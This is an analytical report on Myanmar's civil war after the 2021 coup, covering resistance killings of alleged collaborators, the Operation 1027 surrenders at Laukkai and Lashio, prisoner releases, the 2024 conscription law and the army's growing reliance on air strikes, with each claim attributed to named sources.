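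Some victims had no connection with the militias. In February 2022 a group in Ayadaw township shot a poet and well-known democracy activist in front of his children, insisting that he had helped the regime. Sixteen local organisations, including the township branch of Suu Kyi's party, demanded a future trial. In Natmauk, Magway, two groups said they had killed a primary school principal in January 2023 for pressing teachers to work with the military. DVB reported that the same groups said they had killed another education worker that March and threatened other regime staff.

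OHCHR regards such people as civilians and says killing them may violate the laws of war. It also finds the army's abuses far greater in scale, with at least 3,857 people killed by July 2023. The army claimed its opponents had killed 6,000 civilians by then, but OHCHR could not verify this. The NUG said it had a code of conduct and had received 185 allegations of war crimes, some against its own side. It did not tell the UN how any of these cases had ended.

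### Did killing Bamar villagers weaken soldiers' loyalty?

There were good reasons to expect the army to split. Many privates and sergeants were fighting in their home regions, and in 2022 Crisis Group reported low morale and a steady trickle of desertions and defections. Many of the early defectors had left because of violence against civilians.

But fewer soldiers changed sides as the violence grew. Recorded burnings increased almost fivefold in the second year after the coup, while defections had slowed sharply by late 2022. The soldiers most troubled by the killings may have left early, and desertion may have followed a different course from defection, so this comparison has limits. Still, if burning Bamar villages had turned many soldiers against the army, there should have been some sign of it in Sagaing, such as a battalion refusing to go on raids. The large surrenders that began in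 late 2023 happened mainly where ethnic armies were winning battles.

Shared ethnicity may have counted for little once soldiers saw a village as an enemy base. Battalion 708 came from near Yangon, so its men were probably strangers in Ye-U. The militias and nationalist monks could also reassure soldiers that true Bamar Buddhists were on their side. The three men in the phone video showed no sign of shame, but their behavior is weak evidence of how other soldiers felt. A defector described the forces around Ye-U as among the worst in the army. The killings probably damaged morale without stopping most units from obeying orders.

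### The dry zone in 2026

ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026) ranks Sagaing first and Magway second among the country's states and regions for recorded political violence from January to July 2026, the same places they held in the second half of 2025. The ranking counts incidents rather than deaths. ACLED also recorded more than a dozen mass killings by the army nationwide in the first half of 2026, with over 450 civilian deaths, nearly 40 per cent of them in the dry zone.

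The raids continued, and air attacks increased. In January, troops burned about 55 homes in Mindon township, Magway, and nearly 1,000 people fled into the forest, according to BNI's *Junta forces torch over 50 homes in Mindon township raids*. An analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies again found that Magway and Sagaing were the most violent regions from April to October, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar military strikes central heartland to crush resistance*. At the end of November, the army defended an air strike on a school in Magway.

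Analysts disagree about how important the region is to the army's plans. Michaels told Reuters that the army's main campaigns were against the Arakan, Kachin and Karen forces, and analysts in the same report saw the fighting in the dry zone as a spillover from the borderlands. But in August ACLED expected the army to push into the centre, because ceasefires with ethnic armies were freeing battalions to move there. The regime was offering talks to the older ethnic armies while demanding that the PDFs surrender.

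## Operation 1027 and the surrenders of 2023 and 2024

Army units first surrendered in large numbers in northern Shan State. On 27 October 2023 the Three Brotherhood Alliance attacked army posts there, near the Chinese border, in an offensive it named Operation 1027 after the date. By April 2024 Mizzima had counted 6,065 soldiers who had surrendered across the country, according to BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Operation 1027 and the Trajectory of the Spring Revolution* (2024). That is about 50% more than the roughly 4,000 soldiers who had registered with the NUG as defectors in more than three years. But the army kept fighting, and many of the soldiers who had surrendered rejoined it.

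### Aims and preparation

The alliance said in its opening statement that it wanted to protect civilians, defend itself, control more territory, stop air strikes and shelling, and end military dictatorship (quoted in CNI News, *Three Brotherhood Alliance starts operation to prevent air strikes*, 2023). It also promised to shut down the online scam companies on the border, a goal it shared with China, which at first tolerated the offensive. The Kokang army also wanted to retake the city of Laukkai, which the Tatmadaw had driven it out of in 2009.

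The Arakan Army's deputy commander, Nyo Twan Awng, told BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor that the alliance had prepared for the operation for almost five years and that COVID-19 had delayed it. Asia Times (2023) traces the three armies' military cooperation in northern Shan State to at least 2014 and treats a smaller campaign in August 2019 as a test run. In that campaign they overran small posts, blew up bridges on the trade routes to China and fired rockets at Pyin Oo Lwin, a garrison town near Mandalay.

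PDFs and other new groups also took part, including the Mandalay PDF, the Karenni Nationalities Defence Force and the Bamar People's Liberation Army (BPLA). The BPLA had sent members north for training about six weeks before the attack. Its commander, Maung Saungkha, said he had known nothing about the plan and that his troops went to whichever town the alliance assigned them. However, USIP's *Myanmar's Resistance Is Making Major Advances* says the NUG and the alliance worked closely to prepare the offensive. Both accounts could be true if the alliance told the NUG's leaders more than it told allied commanders in the field. In either case, the alliance decided where and when to attack.

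### Why the small bases fell

The alliance took the border town of Chinshwehaw on the first morning. Kunlong, which has the main bridge linking Kokang to the rest of Shan State, held out until 13 November, and the base at Mong Kyet until 23 November. By 20 November the alliance claimed to have taken 161 positions along a 260-kilometre front (International Institute for Strategic Studies [IISS], 2023). Many of these were hilltop outposts, so the number overstates how much of the army had been beaten.

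Surprise mattered most in the first days, but after that the garrisons' main problem was isolation. The attackers destroyed bridges on the two main roads to China, and the Ta'ang army and the Mandalay PDF reportedly ambushed supply columns around Kyaukme, according to Asia Times. Garrisons cut off by road had to rely on aircraft, which could bomb the attackers but not retake lost trenches.

The garrisons were also small. Maung Saungkha said a battalion should have nearly 300 men, but that the columns his scouts observed had fewer than 70. He blamed corruption, which fits the defectors' claim that officers left missing men on the rolls to collect their pay. Another cause, according to Fulcrum's *Myanmar Military Losing Control*, was that the armed forces had shifted resources away from the ground army for years.

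Drones made up for much of the alliance's shortage of artillery. PDFs in Sagaing had been using armed drones since late 2021, and the alliance had the money and organisation to use them on a larger scale. Its fighters converted Chinese crop-spraying drones, which cost $8,000 to $16,000 each, to drop 120-millimetre mortar rounds weighing more than 14 kilograms. They flew the drones in swarms to overwhelm the army's handheld jammers, then attacked on the ground.

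The regime's strategy made matters worse. Michaels (2024) reports in *Problems extend beyond battlefield for Myanmar’s battered regime* that in the second week Chinese mediators suggested letting the Kokang and Ta'ang armies run their own areas. The regime refused to concede towns it still held but did not launch a counter-offensive to save them. Some battalions began to move about and fight, but many stayed on exposed hills until the alliance overran them or they surrendered. By early December, three whole battalions had surrendered.

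### The surrender at Laukkai

Laukkai housed a Regional Operations Command, a headquarters one level below a regional military command. It had seven battalions, and sources told Radio Free Asia that up to 2,000 soldiers and militiamen were based there (*Ethnic army overruns junta command center in Myanmar’s Kokang region*). Mizzima (2024) reported that the Kokang army attacked the headquarters in the last week of December and that heavy fighting went on until 3 January. A source close to the Kokang army said the defenders gave up because they were short of supplies and had many wounded.

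The troops defending Laukkai had also lost their air support. Shells from the fighting had injured five people in a Chinese border town, and China protested. According to The Irrawaddy's *Executing Myanmar Junta Generals Will Backfire*, Min Aung Hlaing then stopped air strikes on the troops surrounding Laukkai, and the garrison could not fight its way out.

The garrison surrendered on 4 January 2024. The next day the Kokang army announced that 2,389 soldiers and 1,601 of their relatives had surrendered, according to The Irrawaddy's *MNDAA Liberates Kokang From Myanmar Junta* (2024). Radio Free Asia quoted the alliance as saying that the 2,389 included families, but a breakdown in Narinjara (2024) supports the Kokang army's count. It lists 1,895 soldiers and 228 officers at Laukkai and 266 soldiers at a nearby hill camp, which add up to 2,389 without any relatives. All these figures come from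 the winning side, although Michaels also puts the number of personnel at about 2,400.

Six of the officers were brigadier generals. Moe Kyaw Thu commanded the Laukkai headquarters, and Tun Tun Myint, a former head of the Northeastern Command, ran the Kokang administration. The other four commanded the 55th Light Infantry Division and Military Operations Commands 12, 14 and 16, which are groups of battalions that the army can move around the country. Their presence suggests that units from elsewhere had taken refuge in the city, which would explain why more soldiers surrendered than were normally based there.

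The two sides had negotiated terms that required the soldiers to hand over their small arms in return for safe passage. Some soldiers had already disabled or destroyed larger weapons. They asked to go to Lashio, the seat of the Northeastern Command, and the Kokang army drove them and their families out in its own vehicles. Michaels therefore describes the event as both a conditional surrender and a negotiated withdrawal.

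It is unclear whether Naypyitaw approved the deal. Talks in late December had apparently not settled what would happen to Laukkai, and another round was due on 10 January. Michaels thinks the commanders may have left too early, giving up the regime's best bargaining chip. If they left without approval, six generals disobeyed the leadership together, which three years of appeals for defection had not achieved. But they took their men back to the army's own lines rather than defecting.

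The army punished them anyway. A military source told The Irrawaddy that it took the six by helicopter to Lashio, held them in a cell at the regional command, and then moved them to Naypyitaw. In February, two military sources told AFP that three of the generals had been sentenced to death and three to life imprisonment, as reported in Dawn's *3 Myanmar army officers sentenced to death* (2024). Ye Myo Hein's local sources knew of only five sentences, three of death and two of life imprisonment, according to The Diplomat's *Myanmar Military Tribunal Sentences Brigadier Generals to Death for Kokang Surrender* (2024). Kaung Thu Win, a captain who had defected from the Northeastern Command, told The Irrawaddy that Min Aung Hlaing wanted to deter other senior officers from surrendering.

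### The fall of Lashio

A ceasefire that China brokered on 11 January 2024 stopped most of the fighting in northern Shan State for about five months. Many of the units the alliance had driven out regrouped in Lashio, and both sides prepared for more fighting. Leaders of the alliance and the NUG met secretly to plan it, according to USIP. On 24 June the Ta'ang army and the Mandalay PDF attacked around Kyaukme, and on 5 July the Kokang army attacked Lashio.

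USIP estimates that about 5,000 soldiers defended the city against about 6,000 attackers, including PDFs. The garrison had tanks, artillery and new Chinese-built drones. By July it also included troops from Military Operations Commands 14 and 16, whose commanding generals had surrendered at Laukkai in January. These may not have been the same men who fought at Laukkai, since the two commands had other soldiers and could have received replacements.

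The attackers advanced from five positions around Lashio and slowly broke through its defences. The regime asked the United Wa State Army to intervene. The Wa sent 2,000 troops to Tangyan, a town to the south-east, and on 27 July some of their soldiers entered Lashio. They did not fight, and said they had come to protect their liaison office. The regime had let the Wa move, possibly hoping that the ethnic armies would quarrel over territory, and it lost Tangyan to them without fighting.

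On 25 July the Kokang army announced that it had taken the city, though fighting continued for another nine days. USIP thinks it made the announcement to keep other ethnic armies from claiming a share. On the morning of 3 August a military source told AFP that soldiers holding out in the headquarters were retreating, according to The Diplomat's *Myanmar Resistance Group Claims It Has Fully Captured Key Military HQ* (2024). On 5 August the regime's spokesman admitted that it had lost contact with the commanders on the night of 3 August, according to ABC News' *Strategically important military HQ appears to have fallen to Myanmar resistance*. The army had never lost any of its 14 regional commands before.

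USIP's article puts the dead at around 2,000 soldiers and 500 resistance fighters, and says 4,783 people surrendered, about 2,000 of them soldiers and the rest relatives. If these figures are right, about 1,000 defenders escaped or went uncounted. The figures are one analyst's estimates, and the article openly favours the resistance, so they give only a rough idea of the battle's scale.

The captives included Major General Soe Tint, the highest-ranking officer the resistance had taken since the coup, according to Radio Free Asia (2024). DVB identified two brigadier generals among the others. Soe Tint had recently lost command of the region, and his successor, Soe Hlaing, was stranded in the border town of Muse when the headquarters fell, according to BNI's *Junta appoints new chiefs for command posts seized by revolutionary forces* (2024).

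Residents also told DVB that 100 people, including nine medical workers and 21 civilians, had died at the hospital inside the command before the Kokang army took it. The deaths caused anger at the alliance.

### Rakhine and Kayah

The Arakan Army opened another front in Rakhine State on 13 November 2023. The January ceasefire covered only northern Shan State, so the Arakan Army kept advancing. On 11 January 2024 it captured the head of Military Operations Command 19 as he tried to flee a battle, and a few days later it took Paletwa in southern Chin State. In December 2024 it captured the Western Command at Ann, the second regional command that Myanmar's army lost.

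In Kayah State, the Karenni attack on Loikaw in November 2023 showed how hard it was to copy the northern offensive. Karenni forces took about half the city, and video of wounded soldiers surrendering at the university circulated around the world. But the garrison had several battalions and helicopters to supply it. On one day in late November, aircraft reportedly carried out 60 strikes in its support. The attackers' drones were less useful because their software blocked flights near the airport, three kilometres from the city centre. The battle still helped the Karenni elsewhere, because the regime moved troops to Loikaw from other parts of the state and lost several small towns.

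By the end of March 2024, resistance forces had taken up to 53 towns across the country, according to BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor. The alliance had captured 26 of them. The regime had already retaken at least one, Kawlin in Sagaing.

### Why mass surrender did not split the army

A battalion that defected would have had to act before it was beaten, while neighbouring battalions could still attack it. Once surrounded, a battalion had little left to lose by surrendering, and its men only had to follow their commander. At Laukkai the chain of command seems to have worked to the end, since more than 2,000 soldiers surrendered together on terms their generals had arranged.

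This also helps explain why surrenders did not set off a chain reaction. Units gave up because of their own position, and a garrison with food, artillery and an open road could hear about Laukkai and still have no reason to surrender. About two thirds of the soldiers in Mizzima's count surrendered in northern Shan State, and another 1,101 in Rakhine, where the alliance was winning. Only 66 surrendered in Chin State and 66 in Bago. The regional figures add up to nearly 600 more than the count's total, apparently because 566 men appear under both Mon and Karen states, but an error of that kind is too small to explain why surrenders were so concentrated where the army was losing.

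The garrison at Lashio fought for a month and lost perhaps two fifths of its soldiers, even though they knew that the Kokang army had let the men at Laukkai go. Their commanders also knew about the death sentences. It is impossible to say how much the sentences mattered, because Lashio was also larger, better defended and more important to the regime than Laukkai. USIP reports that many soldiers elsewhere surrendered without a fight during the second phase, so the punishment of the six generals cannot have deterred everyone.

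Surrenders did more than defections to arm the resistance. A defector might bring a rifle, whereas the alliance said it had seized eight tanks, 16 armoured vehicles, two vehicles carrying rocket launchers and at least 20 artillery pieces in three months. The captured territory also gave PDFs in the dry zone a supply route to arms markets in northern Shan State. But the resistance rarely gained trained crews, because most of the men who surrendered did not join it, and those who surrendered at Laukkai were released.

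### What became of the prisoners

The Kokang army held the soldiers it captured at Lashio for much longer than those at Laukkai, but released most of their relatives quickly. It freed 385 on 6 August 2024 and another 445 the next day, Burma News International reported. In Rakhine the Arakan Army released more than 1,200 relatives in at least five groups, according to DMG. Holding prisoners was expensive, and neither army wanted the added burden of holding their children for long.

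Europa Press' *Rebeldes del este de Birmania liberan a 500 prisioneros* reports that the Kokang army captured about 4,000 soldiers and relatives at Lashio and freed about 3,000 of them in 2024. It released more after returning the city to the regime in April 2025. In January 2026 it freed about 500 prisoners, officially for good behaviour. Sources close to the matter said the real reason was the prisoners' health, since they lived mainly on rice and lentil soup and many were falling ill.

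In June 2026 the Kokang army handed nearly 200 more prisoners to the Northeastern Command, according to BNI's *MNDAA releases nearly 200 PoWs in Lashio* (2026). Earlier groups were mainly sick and elderly soldiers, but this one also included younger men. According to the report, more than 1,000 soldiers were returned in the first half of 2026 and more than 3,000 in all. These totals do not fully match the earlier ones, probably because only some counts include relatives.

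Some of the men freed in one January release went to military hospitals and others to bases, according to Myanmar Now's *Kokang army releases more than 80 junta soldiers captured in Lashio*. It is unclear how many of the released soldiers fought again, but the army could decide what to do with them, which it could not do with a defector in Karen territory.

### The escape from Mese

Eighty-three men escaped with nine guns from a Karenni prison at Mese at about one in the morning on 18 January 2026. Kantarawaddy Times' *Monthly Summary of Key Events in Karenni (January 2026)* (2026) gives the most detailed account, based largely on statements by the Interim Executive Council, the Karenni resistance government that ran the prison. The men had planned the escape for about three months, dividing into groups, agreeing on meeting points and collecting food and SIM cards. Two prison staff face charges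 of helping them.

By this account, Karenni forces killed eight of the escapees and recaptured two. Thailand held 68 who had crossed the border, including a major, and handed them to the Myanmar military on 26 January. BNI's *Thai Army returns 68 escapees from Karenni resistance-run prison to Myanmar military* (2026) also gives the figure of 68, but reports 81 escapees and 13 recaptured.

Mathieson takes the escape as evidence against claims that the army's morale had collapsed. His strongest support is a Thai media report that the men had asked to return to the Myanmar military. They had also taken a serious risk, and eight died. At the least, months or years in resistance custody had not persuaded these men to change sides.

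The escape does not show that the men were loyal to the army, since prisoners in most wars try to escape. Many of them probably had families on army bases. Mese is on the Thai border, so Thailand was the obvious way out, and a source told BNI that Thailand's agreements with Myanmar required it to return soldiers. A man who expected to be sent back had good reason to say he wanted to go, especially with his major in the same group. The council also blamed informants working for the regime, according to Myanmar Now's *Karenni resistance halts manhunt for prison escapees*, though it had an interest in presenting the escape as more than a failure by its own guards. Other prisoners stayed behind, and the escape is not evidence of what they or the soldiers still serving thought.

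About 90 prisoners had broken out of Kokang army custody in a similar escape in Lashio in October 2024, and more than 50 got away. Humanitarian groups feared that the men Thailand returned would be punished or have to fight again.

### What the defeats cost the army

After Laukkai fell, Min Aung Hlaing reshuffled several senior officials. Sources close to the regime told Michaels that some insiders were considering a change of leader, but no coup against him followed. On 12 August 2024, nine days after the fall of Lashio, Min Aung Hlaing appointed new heads for the Northeastern Command and for Military Operations Command 1 at Kyaukme, although the resistance held both headquarters. The appointments formally preserved the army's structure and gave the surviving units in the region commanders to report to.

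The army also pulled back from places it could no longer supply. It left Kutkai, on the road between Lashio and the Chinese border, three days after the surrender at Laukkai. Withdrawals like this saved men but gave up taxes on border trade and further isolated the remaining garrisons, such as the one at Muse.

The army's most serious losses were in mobile troops. It had long relied on its light infantry divisions and operations commands to rescue garrisons and retake lost ground, and by the summer of 2024 it had used up much of this reserve. According to USIP, a column of 3,000 sent to recapture Myawaddy, on the Thai border, had to retreat without getting close to the town. Michaels (2025) concludes in *Myanmar's war to nowhere* that after the losses between October 2023 and August 2024, the army could no longer use its mobile divisions for counter-offensives.

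In August 2024 USIP saw few ways for the army to recover. A year later the army had partly restored its mobile divisions with conscripts. This helped it retake Nawnghkio, a town on the road from Mandalay to Lashio, in July 2025.

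## The 2024 conscription law

The regime introduced a draft on 10 February 2024, five weeks after the surrender at Laukkai, and used the conscripts to refill the mobile divisions. Critics expected unwilling recruits to desert or turn their guns on their officers. Many did desert, but the army took in new men several times faster than it lost deserters, and by 2025 it was attacking again.

### How many soldiers the army had

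Before the coup, most analysts thought the armed forces had 300,000 to 400,000 members. In early 2023, in USIP's *Myanmar's Military Is Smaller Than Commonly Thought*, Ye Myo Hein estimated that they had about 150,000, including about 70,000 combat troops. He based the estimate on interviews with defectors and deserters, leaked orders and meeting notes, hospital records and battlefield reports.

Analysts had usually estimated the army's size by multiplying its number of units by a standard unit size. But the army had tripled its infantry battalions from 168 in 1988 to 504 in 2007 without finding the men to fill them. From 2001, a battalion was supposed to have 857 members. According to a 2005 document, 284 battalions had fewer than 200 troops and the other 220 had between 200 and 300. At full strength, the 504 battalions would have had about 432,000 men, but on these figures they had at most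 123,000.

By 2023 the army had 522 battalions. One internal document lists 16,687 troops in the 100 battalions of the Light Infantry Divisions, or about 167 each. Ye Myo Hein estimates that the other 422 had 52,000 to 55,000 troops, or fewer than 131 each. A leaked order required commanders to send at least 85 combat troops per battalion to the front, but 14 of the 21 battalions fighting in Karen State had fewer.

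The army's own records were unreliable. A former adjutant told Ye Myo Hein that his main job had been falsifying the number of deserters, whose pay his commander used to attract recruits. This is good reason to distrust high official totals, but it also casts doubt on the internal papers behind the lower estimate. Ye Myo Hein has not published those papers, and many of his informants had left the army. He also does not break down the roughly 80,000 people outside the combat battalions, so more than half of his total is hard to check.

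In USIP's *Myanmar’s Fateful Conscription Law* (2024), he lowered his figure to no more than 130,000 by late 2023. Other estimates have moved towards his. Reuters' *Human‑wave attacks and drones* (2025) cites an IISS estimate of 134,000 for 2025, down from 400,000 before the coup. The army is very unlikely to have lost 266,000 people in four years, so much of that drop is probably a correction to the old figure.

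Recruitment had been falling long before the coup. The Myanmar Defense and Security Institute (MDSI), a research group founded by defectors, estimates that fewer than 15,000 people a year volunteered after the reforms of 2011 and about 10,000 after 2017, according to DMG's *Junta conscripted over 60,000 recruits in 2025, report says* (2026). That left the army more than 12,000 short every year. After 2021 its main recruiting areas rebelled. One deserter told USIP that the army had raised its joining bonus from 500,000 to 2.5 million kyat and was accepting criminals, debtors and drug addicts. The army also trained soldiers' wives to defend bases.

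### Who has to serve

An earlier military government had passed the People's Military Service Law in November 2010 but never used it. USIP suggests that the generals feared conscripts might disrupt operations or turn their weapons on the regime. By 2024 the army was so short of men that the generals put the law into force. In The Japan Times' *Myanmar junta's conscription plan shows toll of fighting rebels* (2024), Richard Horsey of Crisis Group called the shortage the reason for the draft.

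The law covers men aged 18 to 35 and women aged 18 to 27, who must serve for two years. For doctors, engineers and other specialists, the age limit is 45 for men and 35 for women, and the term is three years. In a state of emergency the army can extend service to five years. Students, civil servants, prisoners, the medically unfit and those caring for helpless parents can defer. According to the Danish Immigration Service's *Myanmar* (2025), refusing to serve carries up to three years in prison and forging documents up to five. Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar’s forced conscription* reports a penalty of five years for avoiding the draft and a possible death sentence for deserting after enlistment.

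Hein Htoo Zan (2024) reported in *Myanmar Junta Officials Begin Summoning Draft-Age Residents of Yangon, Naypyitaw* that, according to officials, 14 million people were eligible, about 26 per cent of the population. The regime wanted 60,000 a year, fewer than one in 200 of those eligible. It could therefore meet its target while letting most families avoid the draft, and those with money had the best chance of avoiding it.

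### Lotteries, quotas and abductions

Ward and village officials drew up the first lists from household registers. They held lotteries for the first two rounds, which brought in about 9,000 people, according to *Conscription in Myanmar drives insurgent recruits*. A researcher told Burma News International that in the third round the authorities began seizing people at checkpoints at night and conscripting people deported from Thailand.

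Quotas gave local officials a reason to find men by any means. Burma News International reported that in May 2026 village administrators in Pwintbyu, Magway, had to supply one conscript per village each month. A ward in Hpa-an, the capital of Karen State, had to provide two men or pay for others to take their place, according to its report *Junta Demands Two Conscripts From Hpa-an Town's Ward 3*.

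This led to people being sold as recruits. Burma News International's *Young people abducted in Yangon and sold to Myanmar's junta* describes a man who went to meet a supposed housing broker. Two days later, his flatmate learned that the man had been sold to the army for 1.5 million kyat. A Yangon woman told the BBC that a relative had transferred her husband to another ward for 4 million kyat to fill that ward's quota. The ward administrator admitted referring him to the recruiters but denied that anyone had paid, according to UA.News' *Myanmar ordered to strictly meet conscription quotas*.

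Families also paid to keep their sons out, though this did not always work. One man told AFP that his family had paid officials about $2,000 for his brother-in-law, who was still at a training base. The Straits Times' *Myanmar says it is battling graft in military draft process* includes his account and reports a rare admission by the defence ministry in November 2026. The ministry said it had acted against 102 people for extortion and 97 for unauthorised conscription, and promised to stop night arrests and paid substitution. It blamed "unscrupulous individuals", but the leaked orders in the BBC's investigation required officials to meet their quotas strictly. In December, DVB reported that some young men had died from beatings while held as substitutes.

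Leaving the country also became harder. Immigration officers at Yangon airport search phones and turn back many young people with valid papers on suspicion of fleeing the draft, according to the Danish Immigration Service.

The army also took people whom the law does not cover. By June 2025 it had reportedly conscripted more than 5,000 stateless Rohingya, although only citizens are liable. It sent some of them to fight the Arakan Army. Radio Free Asia reported that after residents of one camp in Rakhine escaped military training, soldiers beat 40 of their relatives and took them away. The UN verified that the military recruited 482 children in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar* (2025) describes a 17-year-old whom recruiters abducted on his way home from work. Officials issued him an identity card that gave his age as 19.

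Women have had to register since early 2025, and MDSI reported that some began training that June. The Chin Human Rights Organization, a rights group, told the Danish officials that it had no confirmed evidence of conscripted women fighting on the front line.

### How many conscripts there are

The regime announced in 2024 that each batch would have about 5,000 men, but it does not publish totals. DMG's *Junta shows signs of resurgence as resistance forces face mounting challenges* (February 2026) credited the army with "hundreds of thousands of conscripts" but also reported that the 20th batch was under way. At 5,000 men per batch, that makes 100,000 at most. DVB's *Nearly 100,000 males ‘conscripted’ into military since 2024 law enforced* gives 96,000 for the first 20 batches, an average of 4,800 per batch.

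*An army of unwilling soldiers* (Khin Yi Yi Zaw, 2026) reports that the 30th batch of conscripts was in training in November 2026. Thirty batches would total 150,000 conscripts at 5,000 each, or 144,000 at DVB's average of about 4,800. The BBC's October estimate of about 100,000 therefore looks low unless recent batches were much smaller. Even the size of the first batch is uncertain. DVB's *Only 12 percent of conscripts return home after two-year military service ends* (2026) puts it at 5,155 men, citing sources close to the regime, while a research group counted just over 4,300, according to Burma News International.

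These totals count everyone who entered training through the official batches, including men who have since died, deserted or been captured. They may miss people taken outside the batches, since some bases reportedly demanded ten extra men from each village. According to MDSI, the army gained about 4,700 conscripts and 400 volunteers a month in 2025, or roughly 61,000 in the year. That is six times its intake in 2020 and nearly half of Ye Myo Hein's estimate of the whole army's size in late 2023.

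### Making unwilling men fight

In April 2024 two recruiters found a ship worker asleep and drunk on a Yangon street and put him on a bus to a recruitment centre. He later told the Karen Human Rights Group (KHRG) that soldiers there asked each man whether he would serve and beat anyone who refused until he agreed. At the training school, soldiers made 200 trainees beat a man who had tried to escape. Afterwards the trainees could no longer recognise his face. The beating frightened the trainees and taught them that they could not count on one another for help.

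Basic training officially lasted 12 weeks at first and 15 later. Sources told the Danish Immigration Service that the army often cut it to one or two months, and sometimes to three or four weeks. But the ship worker trained for about five months, and Michaels found that many conscripts received extra instruction after the basic course. The army seems to have rushed some men to the front and prepared others more carefully.

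The army then put conscripts in units with a small core of regulars. Burma News International's *Conscripts Make Up Over 70 Percent of Myanmar Junta's Frontline Troops* (2026) describes a July 2026 roster for Infantry Battalion 421, obtained by Captain Zin Yaw. It lists 152 people at the front, including 11 officers, 22 regular soldiers and 109 conscripts, but these three groups add up to only 142. Conscripts made up 77 per cent if the true total is 142, and between 72 and 78 per cent if it is 152, depending on who the other ten were. Both totals support the headline figure of over 70 per cent, though it describes one battalion and comes from an opponent of the army.

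On these figures, each regular soldier served alongside about five conscripts. Zin Yaw says the regulars stay in the core of a unit while conscripts take the flanks and the most dangerous positions. Nay Lin, a conscript who defected to the Arakan Army in 2025, said his commander stood near the perimeter fence during fighting and ordered his aides to shoot anyone who retreated. He said he saw an aide kill two men.

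In October 2025, resistance fighters held Pazun Myaung, a village between Yangon and Naypyitaw, for a week against artillery, drones and repeated infantry assaults. One of them, Khant, told Reuters that whenever a soldier died another took his place, and that commanders seemed to be threatening some of the soldiers at gunpoint. Two fighters said the army's troops had previously fled quickly once their losses mounted. Khant could not have known for certain which attackers were conscripts, but his account fits what Nay Lin saw.

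The army also uses families to control conscripts. MDSI told Human Rights Watch that the army detains relatives of missing conscripts as hostages. The army had long threatened soldiers' families on its bases, and this practice extends the threat to civilian households.

Some conscripts, however, joined without being forced. The army pays conscripts reliably, and in July 2025 it set up a committee to help them find work after their service. Michaels reports that these incentives persuaded some very poor young men, especially from the slums, and that the army's party, the USDP, used cash to recruit thousands more.

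The promise of release after two years may also have persuaded some men to wait instead of risking an escape. But DVB could account for only 631 discharges among the 5,155 men in the first batch. The count may be incomplete, and nobody has said how many of the others died or had to stay on. If later batches fare no better, conscripts will have less reason to wait.

### Did conscripts turn the war?

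MDSI's researchers, who oppose the regime, say the draft made possible the army's counter-offensives in northern Shan, Chin and Kayin states and in Sagaing, Mandalay and Tanintharyi regions. RSIS, a Singapore research school, likewise describes the offensives of 2025 as "enabled by escalated conscription". One reason may be that battalions could send more men to the front. Battalion 421's roster shows about 150 people there in 2026, whereas three years earlier many battalions in Karen State could not send 85. Extra men also let the army rest exhausted units.

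Fighters and defectors give other explanations. Sanay, who fought near Mogok, told Reuters that his side was losing ground ultimately because of Chinese pressure, which had cut its weapons supply. Zin Yaw told DMG that the army had not necessarily become much better at fighting, and that the resistance had lost momentum while it rebuilt its forces and replaced its ammunition. Arab News' *Myanmar army shifts to offense as resistance weakens in bloody civil war* (2026) adds infighting among the army's opponents. The army had also replaced many inexperienced officers after Operation 1027.

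The army probably needed the draft to recover, because in 2024 it no longer had enough mobile troops to counter-attack. Conscripts would have been much less likely to retake so much territory from opponents with full supplies of ammunition.

### The defections that did not come

In February 2024 Ye Myo Hein predicted in a USIP commentary that conscripts would probably become "internal subversives, defectors and untrustworthy subordinates" and hasten the army's end. He was partly right about desertion. The NUG counted about 20,000 deserters, most of them new conscripts, between July 2024 and August 2026, or about 770 a month. USIP had earlier estimated 15,000 from the coup to the second half of 2024, or roughly 360 a month. The figures come from different sources, but they suggest that the monthly rate roughly doubled.

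The army could replace these losses because it was taking in about 4,800 conscripts a month. At that average, it had drafted around 130,000 men by August 2026. Even if every deserter the NUG counted was a conscript, deserters would make up about 15 per cent of the men drafted. On the same assumption, the 3,874 defectors the NUG recorded over the same period would make up 3 per cent. In August 2025 Michaels found that conscripts appeared to be fighting effectively and had not deserted or defected en masse.

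Conscripts who wanted to leave the army could not easily do so. The ship worker from Yangon surrendered in May 2025, when Karen forces and their allies captured his camp on the Thai border. The Karen sent him and 45 others across the river to Thailand to avoid detaining them. Thailand returned them to Myanmar, and the army put him back in the field. He walked away alone in April 2026, weak from hunger, and met Karen soldiers while looking for water. Another conscript surrendered to the Karen that month after an ambush killed or wounded almost everyone in his column. Both men told KHRG that many soldiers wanted to leave or that escape was difficult, but neither described any plan to turn a unit against its officers.

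Joining the resistance was also becoming less attractive. In July 2026 a PDF section commander told AFP that even fighters who had joined years earlier were starting to doubt they would win. Early in the draft, nearly 1,000 people eligible for conscription had sought training with the NUG's forces instead, about a ninth of the number the army took in its first two rounds. Others joined ethnic armies, but many young people left the country.

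By 2026 some resistance groups were short of willing fighters themselves. MoeMaKa's *Civil War and Forced Recruitment* (2026) reports that long deployments, heavy casualties and poor command had increased desertion from armed groups, and that some were recruiting by force to replace the fighters they had lost. The Arakan Army had made military service compulsory in March 2025 and, two months later, banned men and women from leaving Rakhine.

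## Aircraft and drones in place of ground troops

After its defeats in late 2023, the army had too few infantry to relieve its garrisons or retake lost towns, so it increasingly bombed places its soldiers could not reach. ACLED's *Four years after the 2021 coup in Myanmar* finds that this let the army spread fear while limiting its own casualties. Air power also made the army less dependent on its most reluctant soldiers. A ground raid on a village took perhaps 100 men willing to march there and fight, while a jet with a crew of one or two could bomb it and return to a guarded base. By 2025 conscription had eased the infantry shortage, but the bombing still increased.

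### Counting air strikes

Every total of air strikes depends on what its compilers count as one strike. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) counts all the strikes on one place in one day as a single event, and treats strikes during active fighting as part of the battle. In August 2026 the Arakan Army reported an attack by up to eight aircraft that lasted about an hour, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which ACLED would normally record as one event. The 60 strikes that aircraft reportedly carried out at Loikaw on one day in 2023 might be recorded as part of a battle and not as air strikes.

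A BBC analysis of ACLED data found at least 600 air attacks in the first two years after the coup. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta’s Aerial Menace* has a separate count for most of 2025. The Nation reports a UN report's figures for the months around the election, and The Straits Times' *Myanmar military airstrike on village school kills at least 30 people* (2026) gives the NUG's total since the coup.

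| Period | Military air strikes | What is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 to January 2023 | at least 600 | air attacks in ACLED's data | BBC |
| January to May 2023 | 197 | strike events | ACLED |
| January to May 2024 | 640 | strike events | ACLED |
| January to May 2025 | 1,134 | strike events | ACLED |
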